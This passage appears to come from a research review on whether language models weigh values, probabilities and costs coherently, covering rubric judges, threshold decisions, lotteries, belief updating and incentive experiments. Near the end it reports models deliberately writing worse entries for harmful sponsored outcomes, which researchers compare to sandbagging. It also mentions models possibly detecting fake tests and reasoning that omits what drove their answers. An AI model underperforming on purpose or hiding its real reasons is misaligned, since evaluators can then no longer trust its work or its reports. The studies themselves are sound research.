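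The models' treatment of extreme virtues only partly fits this pattern. If a bad deed dominates and a larger good deed hardly compensates for it better than a smaller one, the models shouldn't especially favour a hero with a minor wrong over someone with two small virtues, yet they prefer the hero. If the models generally give extreme behaviour more weight, that would explain both this preference and why they rank an extreme wrong with a minor virtue below two minor wrongs.

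Zhang and colleagues also asked 25 people to compare ten pairs of profiles. In five pairs, one profile had a much higher sum, and people agreed with the models' combined ranking in 114 of 125 choices (91 per cent). The other five pairs set an extreme virtue with a minor wrong against two minor virtues. All ten models favoured the profile with the extreme virtue in all five pairs, but people did so in only 78 of 125 choices (62 per cent), and the confidence interval, from 49 to 76 per cent, includes an even split.

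Judging a person also differs from judging an action by its consequences. Someone who enters a burning car to save a stranger is probably brave on other occasions too, so one extreme act can justifiably change our view of the whole person. But one large benefit of a new park gives no reason to think better of the park's other effects. A model could therefore give extreme acts extra weight when it judges character and still simply add up the consequences when it judges plans.

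### Bundles of outcomes and added consequences

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) contains the closest test of bundles. Models read a list of items ranked by preference and judge which of two bundles of these items is better according to the ranking. In one version, the bundles are the same size, but one has some better and some worse items than the other. In another, a single highly ranked item is compared with a bundle of lower-ranked ones, sometimes more than 20. As with the council's two plans, the ranking alone doesn't determine which bundle is better in either version.

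The models showed what the paper calls a lexicographic bias. A lexicographic rule compares bundles by their top-ranked items and uses the rest only to break ties, so one highly ranked item beats any number of lower ones.

This rule is coherent and even compatible with adding, but only if the values are very unequal. For example, if the lowest item has a value of 1 and the value doubles at each step up, the twenty lowest items add up to 1,048,575 and the next one is worth 1,048,576. Few people would value twenty-one ordinary things this way. The models were also inferring someone's preferences from a list, so we can't tell from the bias how the models themselves would value outcomes.

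Models differ in how often they answer that a list leaves a question open. Some prompts that asked which items belong at the top of a list offered "uncertain" as an answer. GPT-5.2 chose it 63 per cent of the time, while Gemini never did.

Other experiments add a consequence to a dilemma. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people and models decided whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. When the description included the harm a ban would prevent, people's preferences shifted moderately, but some models reversed theirs completely. Models from the GPT-4 and Claude series also reversed their preferences completely when the description mentioned sleepless nights and anxiety. The paper calls some models "hyper-utilitarian", meaning that they let a stated consequence override everything else.

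That reading may be too strong. If a fifth of a group changes its mind, the group's overall answer shifts moderately, even though each of those people has reversed completely. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time behaves more like one person than like a group. A model that was almost undecided could also reverse its choice after a small change in how it values the options. A fairer test would vary the size of each added consequence and record how large it has to be before the model changes its answer.

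*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly varies how many lives an action saves and how many it sacrifices, from one saved for every ten lost to ten saved for every one lost. When the dilemmas were in text, most models became more willing to act as the ratio improved. For Llama 3.2 90B, the probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6. When the models saw the dilemmas as images, the ratio often had less effect on their willingness to act. A probability of 0.6 at the best ratio needn't mean that the model miscounts, because many people also refuse to sacrifice one person to save ten.

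These dilemmas increase the amount of one kind of consequence, not the number of different consequences. A search found no experiments that give an action two, then four, then eight separate consequences, though some may exist. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) comes close by adding details that shouldn't matter morally, but it lists the number of details among the things it didn't vary. These experiments therefore don't show whether models become less consistent as an action's consequences increase in number, which would be the most useful thing to know about the hypothesis that models fail at combining consequences.

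Choices between options with several features offer some indirect evidence. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), language models chose between drugs, policies and pieces of software. A statistical model fitted to some of their choices predicted the others well, so the language models weighed the features in a fairly regular way. But they often misreported which feature had mattered most. When asked directly, they named the most influential feature 57 per cent of the time for drugs, 70 per cent for policies and 56 per cent for software. In some of the mismatches, but not all, two features had nearly equal influence.

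### When the criteria have no weights

A model often has to combine several judgements without being told how much each should count. This happens when developers use one model to grade another's answers by a rubric, a written list of criteria. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers to the question of how to get to campus, graded on four criteria. Answer A meets the first two by naming two ways to travel and mentioning the cost. Answer B meets the other two by recommending one way and using at most 12 words. A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 if the first two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, but B wins by the same margin if the weights are swapped. The rubric allows both weightings, so it doesn't determine a winner.

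When each of two answers is better on some criterion, a judge that names a winner must have relied on some further assumption. Pan and colleagues call it silent value completion when the judge doesn't state that assumption. They tested for this with five criteria, such as correctness and brevity, and told the models which answer was better on each, so the models only had to combine those judgements. The models could name a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each answer had an advantage, they had to reply that the case was undetermined. They were not allowed to decide by counting criteria or inventing weights.

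Six open-weight models without reasoning judged all the easy cases correctly, including 2,566 pairs with a clear winner and 289 ties. When the criteria conflicted, as they did in 1,345 pairs, the models still named a winner in 9 per cent (Mistral Small) to 81 per cent (GLM-4-9B) of cases.

Many of these choices depended on which answer came first. When Pan and colleagues swapped the two answers, GLM-4-9B picked the same position both times in 766 pairs and the same answer in only 176. Across the six models, 577 choices named the same winner in both orders, and every one followed the majority of the criteria, a rule the instructions had banned. So in some cases these models did have a stable way of combining judgements.

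Counting advantages also differs from the lexicographic bias, because it favours the option with more advantages, while a lexicographic rule favours the option with the single best advantage. The difference may come from the format, since a ranked list draws attention to its top item and a rubric presents its criteria as equally important. Models may therefore have no general rule for combining considerations and use whichever rule the format suggests.

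Reasoning nearly removed the errors. In a version of the test with every possible pattern of advantages, three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements where the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol, a more advanced model, then graded the actual texts of the answers. When given the explicit rule, it named no winner in any of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. When the instructions left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 and didn't state its assumption in 119 of those. These instructions allowed it to name a winner, but someone who reads only the verdict can't tell that the model supplied the weights itself.

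Models and people can disagree about the individual criteria as well as their weights. Pan and colleagues selected 23 pairs of answers on which four people had agreed in their judgements of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and had found that these criteria conflicted. Even with the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. Each time, it had correctly applied the rule to its own judgements of the criteria, but those judgements differed from the four people's.

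People's judgements show how much this can matter. Pan and colleagues took comparisons in which a rater had judged the three criteria and also picked an overall winner, and applied the explicit rule to the criteria. The rule picked the wrong winner in 16 of 2,707 cases when it used the rater's own judgements, and in 780 (29 per cent) when it used the average judgements of three other raters. None of these cases required weighing one criterion against another, so the additional errors came entirely from using other people's judgements of the single criteria.

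## Do models weigh probabilities and costs consistently when they choose?

Most experiments on bundles present every consequence as certain. Most real decisions involve uncertain consequences, so the chooser needs probabilities as well as values. These decisions are easier to test in one way, because a question can state the costs, and arithmetic then settles which action is best for a given probability. Large recent models do fairly well on such tests, especially when they reason first or when the prompt contains a probability. Small models that answer at once often choose an action that doesn't fit the probability they stated one line earlier, though training corrects much of this.

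### The threshold rule

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can combine a belief with two costs. In one case, an academic adviser has to decide whether to offer support to a student who may drop out. The student is 27, has no scholarship, and passed none of nine courses in two semesters. Unnecessary support costs 100, while failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000.

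Let p be the adviser's belief that the student will drop out, c_FP the cost of acting needlessly (a false positive), and c_FN the cost of failing to act (a false negative). If she offers support, she wastes c_FP with probability 1 − p. If she doesn't, she loses c_FN with probability p. Offering support is at least as good when

(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN). Dividing by the sum of the costs gives the threshold rule, which is to act when

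p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

For this student the threshold is 100 / 1,100, or about 0.091. An adviser who puts the risk at 0.30 expects to lose 70 by offering support and 300 by holding back, so she should offer support even though the student will probably stay. At a risk of 0.05, she expects to lose 95 by offering support and 50 by holding back, so she should hold back. Swapping the two costs raises the threshold to 0.909. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 1 and 10 give the same threshold as 100 and 1,000.

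The rule assumes that the stated costs measure how bad each error is. If the costs are sums of money, someone who considers losing 1,000 more than ten times as bad as losing 100 can act at risks below 0.091 and still maximise expected utility. Departing from the threshold is therefore clear evidence of inconsistency only if the question specifies how bad each loss is, or if the chooser applies different thresholds to the same stakes.

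### Lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities they had fitted to models' choices extend to gambles. They had models compare lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing, and fitted a separate utility to each lottery from the answers. They then compared it with the expected utility of the lottery's possible outcomes. If $100 has a utility of 2 and $0 a utility of −1, the lottery's expected utility is 0.5. If its fitted utility is 0.8, the error is 0.3.

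More capable models had a smaller average error. This was also true for implicit lotteries, where the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" covers several possible winners, so its utility should be close to the average utility of each candidate winning, weighted by their chances. For these lotteries, the correlation between a model's error and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was −0.68.

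Fitted utilities have no natural zero, which is a problem when adding up the utilities of a bundle but not when comparing a lottery's own utility with its expected utility. Adding 2 to every utility raises both by 2, because the probabilities of the lottery's results sum to 1.

The result still depends on how the researchers measured the distances between outcomes. A Thurstonian fit estimates these distances from how often a model picks one outcome over another, whereas expected utility requires distances that reflect how much risk the model would take to get the better outcome. If the two kinds of distance differ, a model that is consistent about risk could fail the test. A model could also pass on lotteries with even odds by valuing each one at the midpoint of its two outcomes, without considering the probabilities. Only lotteries with unequal odds can rule this out.

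Mazeika and colleagues also wrote 20 short scenarios in which each of two starting states could lead to a good or a bad outcome. In one scenario, the chance of the good outcome was 70 per cent from one starting state and 20 per cent from the other. The larger the model, the more closely its utilities for the starting states matched what the outcomes and their probabilities implied. The match was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. This suggests that larger models value a state partly for what it is likely to lead to.

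### Testing the axioms

Preferences over lotteries fit expected utility if they satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery with A and C as its prizes is exactly as good to her as B. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery with A as a prize to the same lottery with B in its place.

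Independence is the axiom people most famously seem to break. Someone who prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 should also prefer a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 to a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, because dividing both chances by four doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility. Yet many people choose the $3,000 in the first case and the chance of $4,000 in the second. The economist Maurice Allais described a similar pattern in 1953. These choices don't show which axiom has failed. Helzner (2026) points out in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that the philosopher Isaac Levi explained Allais's pattern without giving up independence, by allowing that people can't compare some pairs of options.

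Tak and colleagues gave models choices that test all four axioms and measured how often the models satisfied them. Models that reasoned before answering scored higher, across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality, and Andrews describes their results as widespread violations.

They then examined one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. It chose between a certain sum S and a probability p of a larger gain G, while the researchers varied the amounts, the probability and the wording. Its choices switched sharply from the certain sum to the gamble at about the point where p × G exceeded S. To check whether it distorted probabilities, they fitted the curve

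w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

Here w(p) is the weight that the chooser gives to an outcome with probability p. If α and β are both 1, the weight equals the probability. The model's curve was nearly straight, whereas psychologists often find that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The model also valued money in proportion to the amount.

These questions gave every number explicitly, so the results mainly show that the model can multiply and that it treats dollars as utilities by default. It also readily stopped maximizing expected dollars. When the prompt asked it to imagine being afraid, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When the prompt suggested anger, it gambled more often, even when the gamble was worth less than the certain sum. Steering the model by changing its internal activity had milder effects, and when it was steered toward fear,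 its choices still depended on the gamble's expected value.

The same model also strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance of winning to an unknown chance. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it can conflict with expected utility. But one such choice doesn't prove a conflict, because someone who suspects that the unknown chance is below 50 per cent should avoid it. A better test would also offer a bet on the opposite result of the same uncertain event. If one result has less than an even chance, the other must have more, so she has no reason to avoid both bets.

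### A scale instead of a verdict

An axiom test treats a tiny mistake and an enormous one alike. Helzner therefore measures how strongly expected utility influences a chooser's decisions. For two options, his model gives the probability of choosing a over b as

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (EU(a) − EU(b))))

EU stands for expected utility, and α is the chooser's sensitivity to it (unrelated to the α in the previous formula). At α = 0, she chooses at random. If a's expected utility is 0.2 higher than b's, she picks a about 88 per cent of the time at α = 10 and about 98 per cent at α = 20. As α grows without limit, the probability that she picks the better option approaches 100 per cent.

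Helzner applied this to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both old models by 2026. Each model sorted insurance claims and chose between bets on urns with partly unknown contents. He varied the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and checked whether α changed in an orderly way. He found that it did in two of the four combinations of model and task. The estimates support comparisons only within one design, so he doesn't rank the models.

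The method estimated α fairly precisely but couldn't separate the chooser's beliefs from her utilities. An adviser may offer support because she thinks the student will probably drop out, or because she thinks dropping out would be bad enough to justify support even if the risk is small. Her choice alone doesn't show which is true, so a researcher needs separate evidence about her beliefs to find out what she values.

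### Updating a belief and acting on it

Asking a model for probabilities gives evidence of how likely it judges outcomes to be, but its answers may be inconsistent with one another. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that models' stated probabilities often broke the rules of probability theory, in much the same ways as people's do. One of those rules is that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening must sum to 1.

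Beliefs should also respond to evidence by the right amount. Suppose that 30 per cent of students drop out, and that failing every course is three times as common among those who drop out as among those who stay. For a student who has failed every course, Bayes' theorem raises the odds of dropping out from 3:7 to 9:7, a probability of about 0.56. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the updated probabilities that models gave with the correct updates of their earlier ones. The average difference was as high as 30 per cent. If that means percentage points, it is like estimating this student's risk at 0.86 instead of 0.56.

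Pal and colleagues also found that models often acted against their beliefs. On a betting market, many didn't bet in the direction of what they believed. By the threshold rule, a contract that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens is worth buying when the event is more than 50 per cent likely. A model that puts the probability at 70 per cent and bets against the event is therefore making a mistake by its own estimate. These inconsistencies appeared even in models whose answers were highly accurate, or whose stated probabilities closely matched how often they were right.

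Other evidence on updating is mixed. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues found that larger models' updates agree more closely with the theorem. But they calculated beliefs from the probabilities that a model assigns to text, so a model could do well on their test and still state poor probabilities. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 beliefs from Llama 3.1 70B as it played two-player poker. These beliefs were closer to an estimate based on the cards alone than to one that also used the opponent's actions, although the difference was small.

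### What do a model's choices imply about its costs?

People who ask a model for a diagnosis rarely say how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, so the model has to weigh the two errors itself. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, infer how it weighs them from its choices. Economists call preferences inferred from choices revealed preferences. For example, suppose a doctor treats every patient whose risk of illness she puts above 0.2 and no others. Applying the threshold rule in reverse gives a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so she acts as if a missed illness were four times as bad as a false alarm.

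The researchers tested GPT-5 with both high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The cases involved structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in infants. In one conversation, the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition. In another, it received the same evidence and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

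Deferral has its own cost, so it is the best choice only in a middle range of probabilities. If a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 4 and a deferral 0.5, the lowest expected cost comes from ruling out the illness below a probability of 0.125, diagnosing it above 0.5, and deferring in between. Real choices don't follow these thresholds exactly, so the researchers used a formula like Helzner's, in which a model picks an action less often as its expected cost rises. They then looked for the costs that best fit the model's choices. This method gives only the ratios between the costs.

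They then counted how often a model had picked the action with the lowest expected cost, given its beliefs and the costs in question:

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from its choices | Inferred costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt | Inferred costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
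| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |

Each model's choices were often consistent with some set of costs, but usually not with the costs it reported when asked. The models often rated a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their choices implied. Asking a model for its priorities is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do.

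Some scores in the middle column may overstate how well the models combined probabilities with costs, because in some settings the models almost always deferred. A model that deferred every time would score 100 per cent, since a deferral cost near zero would explain all its choices, whatever probabilities it stated.

The most striking change came from adding the model's own probability estimate to the prompt. With high reasoning, GPT-5's consistency rose from 74.6 to 100 per cent, even though the estimate added no information about the patient. One explanation is that GPT-5 forms a new estimate each time it reasons, which differs from the one it gave in the other conversation. If so, many of the apparent failures to combine belief and cost arise because the model's belief changes between conversations.

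But the inferred costs changed too. When the models were given a probability, they became more decisive, as if deferring had become more costly. This made the effect of better information hard to predict. The researchers calculated how much the true probabilities should improve a model's decisions if its costs stayed the same, but the correlation with the actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they used the costs inferred after the change. A developer who gives a model a better risk estimate may therefore also change how cautious it is.

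Telling the models which costs to use usually moved the cost ratios inferred from their choices towards the instructed ratios, but often too far or not far enough. The ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5 per cent of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25 per cent with minimal reasoning.

All of this assumes that a stated probability is a fair measure of what the model believes. The researchers checked this by adding noise to the probabilities and by averaging five answers, and neither changed the inferred costs much. An earlier paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), tests the assumption more directly by looking for links between beliefs and decisions that the stated probability doesn't account for. By one of its measures, using this extra information improved predictions by 15 per cent on average for Llama and by 5 or 6 per cent for the other models. The estimates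 for two of those, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1, were uncertain enough that the true improvement could be zero.

### One belief behind many answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether a single number can explain all of a model's likelihood estimates and decisions about an uncertain event. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game where players hide their roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They prompted each model 16 separate times per case, three times for the likelihood of the event and 13 times for a decision.

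The study estimated one underlying degree of belief per case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of answers correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Less capable models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single stated probability was more than 90 per cent as useful for prediction as all the other answers together.

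In 12 of the 13 decisions, Smolin and Wilder expressed the same four thresholds in three ways. For a threshold of one third, they could give the threshold itself, describe a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. They show the results for three of the models. The strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds and treated the three versions nearly alike. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B departed further from the thresholds, and their choices varied with the wording. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to take a bet than to act in the other two versions, which Smolin and Wilder note aversion to risk could justify. All four thresholds were one third or lower, so the test doesn't show how well models refrain from acting when a false alarm is the worse error.

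A model's belief can depend on what it happens to write while reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in a model's answers for a case. This fits the explanation that GPT-5's estimates differed between conversations, although neither model was GPT-5.

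Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues conclude from the research on beliefs and actions that frontier models (the most capable ones available) are imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers. This description seems right for the narrow decisions in these tests, which have one uncertain event and two or three possible actions. Pal and colleagues' betting results are less favourable, but they predate models such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

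### Two errors in small models

Many organisations can't use a frontier model, because their data must stay in-house or each answer would cost too much or take too long. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues therefore studied six small models: Google's Gemma 4 with 5.1, 8 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 2, 4 and 9 billion.

The researchers took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets, on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures, and turned each case into a short description. For each case, they first asked the model five times for the probability of the event, without mentioning any action or cost, and used the average answer as its reference belief. Then, in a new conversation, they gave the model the same description along with a decision and asked for both a probability and an action.

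Five pairs of costs set the thresholds:

| Cost of acting needlessly | Cost of failing to act | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.091 |

Each pair appeared in eight framings, or ways of presenting the decision. With a threshold of 0.091, for example, one framing offered insurance that cost 100 and paid 1,100 if the student dropped out. Another offered a bet of 100 to win 1,000, and a third offered a choice between a flat fee of 100 and a fee of 1,100 that the model would receive only if the student dropped out. The other five described an intervention, a financial contract, the sale of an asset, the relative cost of the two errors, and the relative reward for the two correct decisions. The prompts never stated the threshold. With two repetitions, this made 200 × 5 × 8 × 2 = 16,000 decisions for each way of prompting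 a model.

The design separates two errors. Belief distortion is the difference between the reference belief and the probability the model states when it decides. Belief-conditional decision error is the share of actions that don't follow from the probability stated in the same answer. Suppose the two costs are equal, so the threshold for acting is 0.5, and the model's reference belief is 0.30. If the model states 0.60 when it decides, and acts, its action follows from its stated belief, but that belief has moved by 0.30. If it states 0.30 and acts, its belief hasn't moved, but the action is wrong because 0.30 is below the threshold.

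Some movement in the stated probability is only random variation between answers. The researchers estimated how large the average difference would be from this alone:

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

Here σ_C is the spread of the probabilities a model states when it decides, and σ_A is the spread of its answers when no decision is mentioned. The formula divides by five because the reference belief is the average of five answers. If both spreads are 0.10, the floor is about 0.087. The excess distortion is the square root of the difference between the squared measured distortion and the squared floor. With this floor, a measured distortion of 0.20 leaves an excess of about 0.18.

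When the models had to answer immediately, between a quarter and a half of their actions contradicted the probability they had just stated, and larger models did hardly any better. A model that ignored the costs and acted whenever its belief was at least 0.5 would do about as well, since for any belief it would be wrong on at most two of the five cost pairs, or 40 per cent.

The larger models made this error much less often when the prompt asked them to reason step by step and compare the expected values. The largest Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models then contradicted themselves in 5 to 8 per cent of decisions, while the three smaller models still did so in at least 15 per cent.

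Reasoning didn't reliably stabilise the models' beliefs. Excess distortion was between 0.16 and 0.24 when the models answered at once, and between 0.10 and 0.27 when they reasoned. A shift in probability from 0.30 to 0.50 is about this size. This is some evidence against the hypothesis that models judge single matters reliably and fail only when they combine them, because the probability changed although the evidence hadn't. Part of the shift may come from the longer prompt or the mention of an action, not from the stakes. Comparing prompts that offer the same actions with and without stakes would show how much.

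### What training changed

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues then trained the models on examples of coherent decisions. Each example paired the model's own reference belief with the action that the threshold rule recommends for that belief. Some models learned to give only the probability and the action, and others to write out the reasoning and calculation first. The examples never included actual outcomes, so the training aimed at coherence rather than accuracy. A model that wrongly put a student's risk at 0.02, for example, would learn to withhold support consistently.

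To test whether the models had learned a general rule, the researchers kept five of the 20 subjects out of training. They also trained each model eight times, leaving out two framings each time. In half of these runs, the two missing framings were similar to each other, such as the bet and the financial contract. In the other half, training included a framing similar to each missing one.

Training the six models to give short answers reduced decision errors for all of them. The improvement carried over almost fully to new subjects, where error rates were within 3 percentage points of those on familiar subjects for five models and lower for the sixth. The models did worse on new framings, still contradicting their stated beliefs in 16 to 43 per cent of decisions when training had included no similar framing.

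Training with written reasoning produced the most coherent decisions overall. On familiar framings, the three models that had already reasoned well erred in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. But on unfamiliar kinds of framing, three models did worse than they had before training when reasoning step by step. These models probably learned calculations tied to the layouts they had practised, since a model that had learned the threshold rule itself should apply it to any wording.

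Training also steadied the models' beliefs, but this time the gains weakened more on new subjects than under new framings. Excess distortion fell to between 0.02 and 0.12 after training on short answers. New framings raised it by at most 0.02, while new subjects doubled or tripled it. A hospital that trains a small model on its own cases can't assume its beliefs will stay steady on a different illness, even if the model applies the costs correctly.

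A model may choose a wrong action in this test without miscalculating. Some prompts ask a model playing an academic adviser to bet on a student dropping out. It may decline a favourable bet because it objects to profiting from a student's failure. The researchers count this as an error because the prompt defines the stakes only in money.

### When a cost is missing

In a further test, the researchers removed one or both costs from half of the questions, replacing each sentence about a cost with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out." The model had to state a probability, report any missing costs, and choose an action only if it had both costs.

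When untrained models answered immediately, they identified what information was missing, or that none was, in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. Always answering that the information was complete would have been right half the time. Reasoning or a worked example helped the larger models, but none got above 87 per cent.

After training on this task, the models were good at noticing a missing cost but worse at making a decision when they had both the probabilities and the costs. The researchers therefore combined two trained models. The first answers briefly and checks whether a cost is missing. If nothing is missing, it passes the case to the second, which was trained only on complete cases and reasons before it decides.

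| System | Right about what was missing | Wrong actions when both costs were present |
|---|---|---|
| One model, short answers | 85–99.7% | 12–27% |
| One model, written reasoning | 59–93% | 9–50% |
| Two models combined | 85–99.7% | 2–18% |

For five of the six base models, the combined system did best on the whole task, getting 88 to 99 per cent of cases fully right. Its advantage over a single model with short answers came entirely from better decisions on the complete cases, since the same model did the checking in both systems.

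The test treats every case with a missing cost as impossible to decide, which is stricter than good practice. Suppose an adviser puts a student's risk of dropping out at 0.9 and knows that failing to help would cost 1,000. Offering support is the better choice unless unnecessary support would cost more than 9,000. If support takes 45 minutes of her time, she can tell that it costs less than 9,000 without knowing the exact figure. But a model that makes this kind of assumption about a missing cost should tell the user, who may not otherwise know.

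## Do a model's judgements of outcomes guide what it does?

Most experiments so far compare a model's answers with each other. A ranking of outcomes helps a model choose actions only if it affects what the model does, and there is little evidence yet of such an effect. When researchers offer a model an outcome it prefers, or tell it what its choice will cause, its behaviour usually changes much less than when they give it an instruction. The reason is hard to establish, partly because these experiments rarely let a model bring about a real outcome.

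### Open-ended questions

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models choose the outcome they rate highest when answering in their own words. For example, they asked each model which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum it would save from a fire if it could save only one. The share of answers that named the option the model gave the highest utility rose with model size and exceeded 60 per cent for the largest models. The researchers conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions.

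A score of 60 per cent is more impressive when there are more options. Picking at random would score 10 per cent with ten paintings and 50 per cent with two. A second choice counts as a failure, so a model could score 60 per cent while always saving its first or second choice.

The test shows that preferences carry over from one kind of question to another, but even a perfect score wouldn't show that the utilities guided the answer. A model might name the most famous painting in both formats because people usually write that it is the best. Both formats also ask only what the model would choose, and its answer has no effect on any painting.

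### Preferred outcomes as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gave models work to do. It started from utilities fitted to seven models' choices. As described earlier, these utilities predicted held-out choices well. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of lives saved in groups defined by religion, nationality or species. Within each group, saving more lives almost always had a higher utility.

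The researchers then told each model that it was entering a writing contest, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. They wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. The tasks were essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three other models judged which entry in each pair was better, without seeing the outcomes.

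If the ranking motivated the model, the entries it wrote for outcomes it preferred should have won more often. The judges picked a winner in 3,865 of 8,400 pairs and called the rest ties. The researchers used the same tasks to test three other changes to the prompt, and the table leaves out ties in each case.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
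| Added plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome had no reliable effect in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while asking the model to try harder improved the entries in 25. The confidence interval allows for a small effect of preferred outcomes, but excludes one close in size to the effect of asking for more effort.

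Win rates didn't rise steadily with the gap in utility between the two outcomes, as they should have if the preferred outcomes just weren't attractive enough. They were highest, at 57.3 per cent, in the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps, but this came from the political policies. Models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked low, and they wrote no better for policies they ranked high than when no outcome was named.

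The plea for effort improved the same tasks, so the models weren't already writing as well as they could. Turning on reasoning for the essays didn't help either. On a coding test, models solved 57.7 per cent of problems for a preferred outcome, 59.5 per cent for a dispreferred one and 57.3 per cent with no incentive. This result adds little evidence, because even a strong plea for effort hadn't raised scores on that test.

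### Harmful outcomes and the fake sponsor

Harmful outcomes did change the models' work. When the sponsor would fund something like bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, models sometimes refused to write. Even after the researchers removed the refusals, the entries lost more often than they won against entries written with no outcome in the prompt. For grant abstracts, the harmful version won only 29.9 per cent of decided pairs. The researchers compare this to sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability.

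This is good evidence that the models took in the outcome, but it doesn't show that they were trying to prevent it. The mention of bioweapons alone might make a model more guarded and its writing shorter. Researchers could test this by telling the model that the sponsor will fund the weapons if it loses. A model trying to prevent the harm should then write better than usual, while one reacting only to the topic should still write worse.

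When one of the researchers presented the results online, a reader objected that the models could probably tell the contest was fake. He replied that the harmful outcomes did change the models' behaviour, though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. He added that two other models had read the written reasoning and found that it rarely expressed suspicion and much more often treated the contest as real.

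The reply answers only part of the objection. Developers train models to be careful with dangerous subjects even in fiction, so a model could write worse for a weapons programme without believing the sponsor was real, though it would need to believe that to try harder to save a thousand lives. Written reasoning can also leave out what affected an answer.

Another reader suggested that training had removed the link between preference and quality. Developers reward models for writing well whatever the subject, so a model may have learned not to let its preferences affect its writing. The essay prompt may have encouraged this too, because it ended with an instruction to focus solely on the topic. The researchers also did not test people, who might not write better essays for a more attractive charity either.

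The largest limitation is that the contest measures effort. A professional translator may care a lot about where her prize money goes and still translate every text equally well. Her preference would show when she picks a charity. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes an earlier experiment by Slama and colleagues that fits this distinction, in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks.

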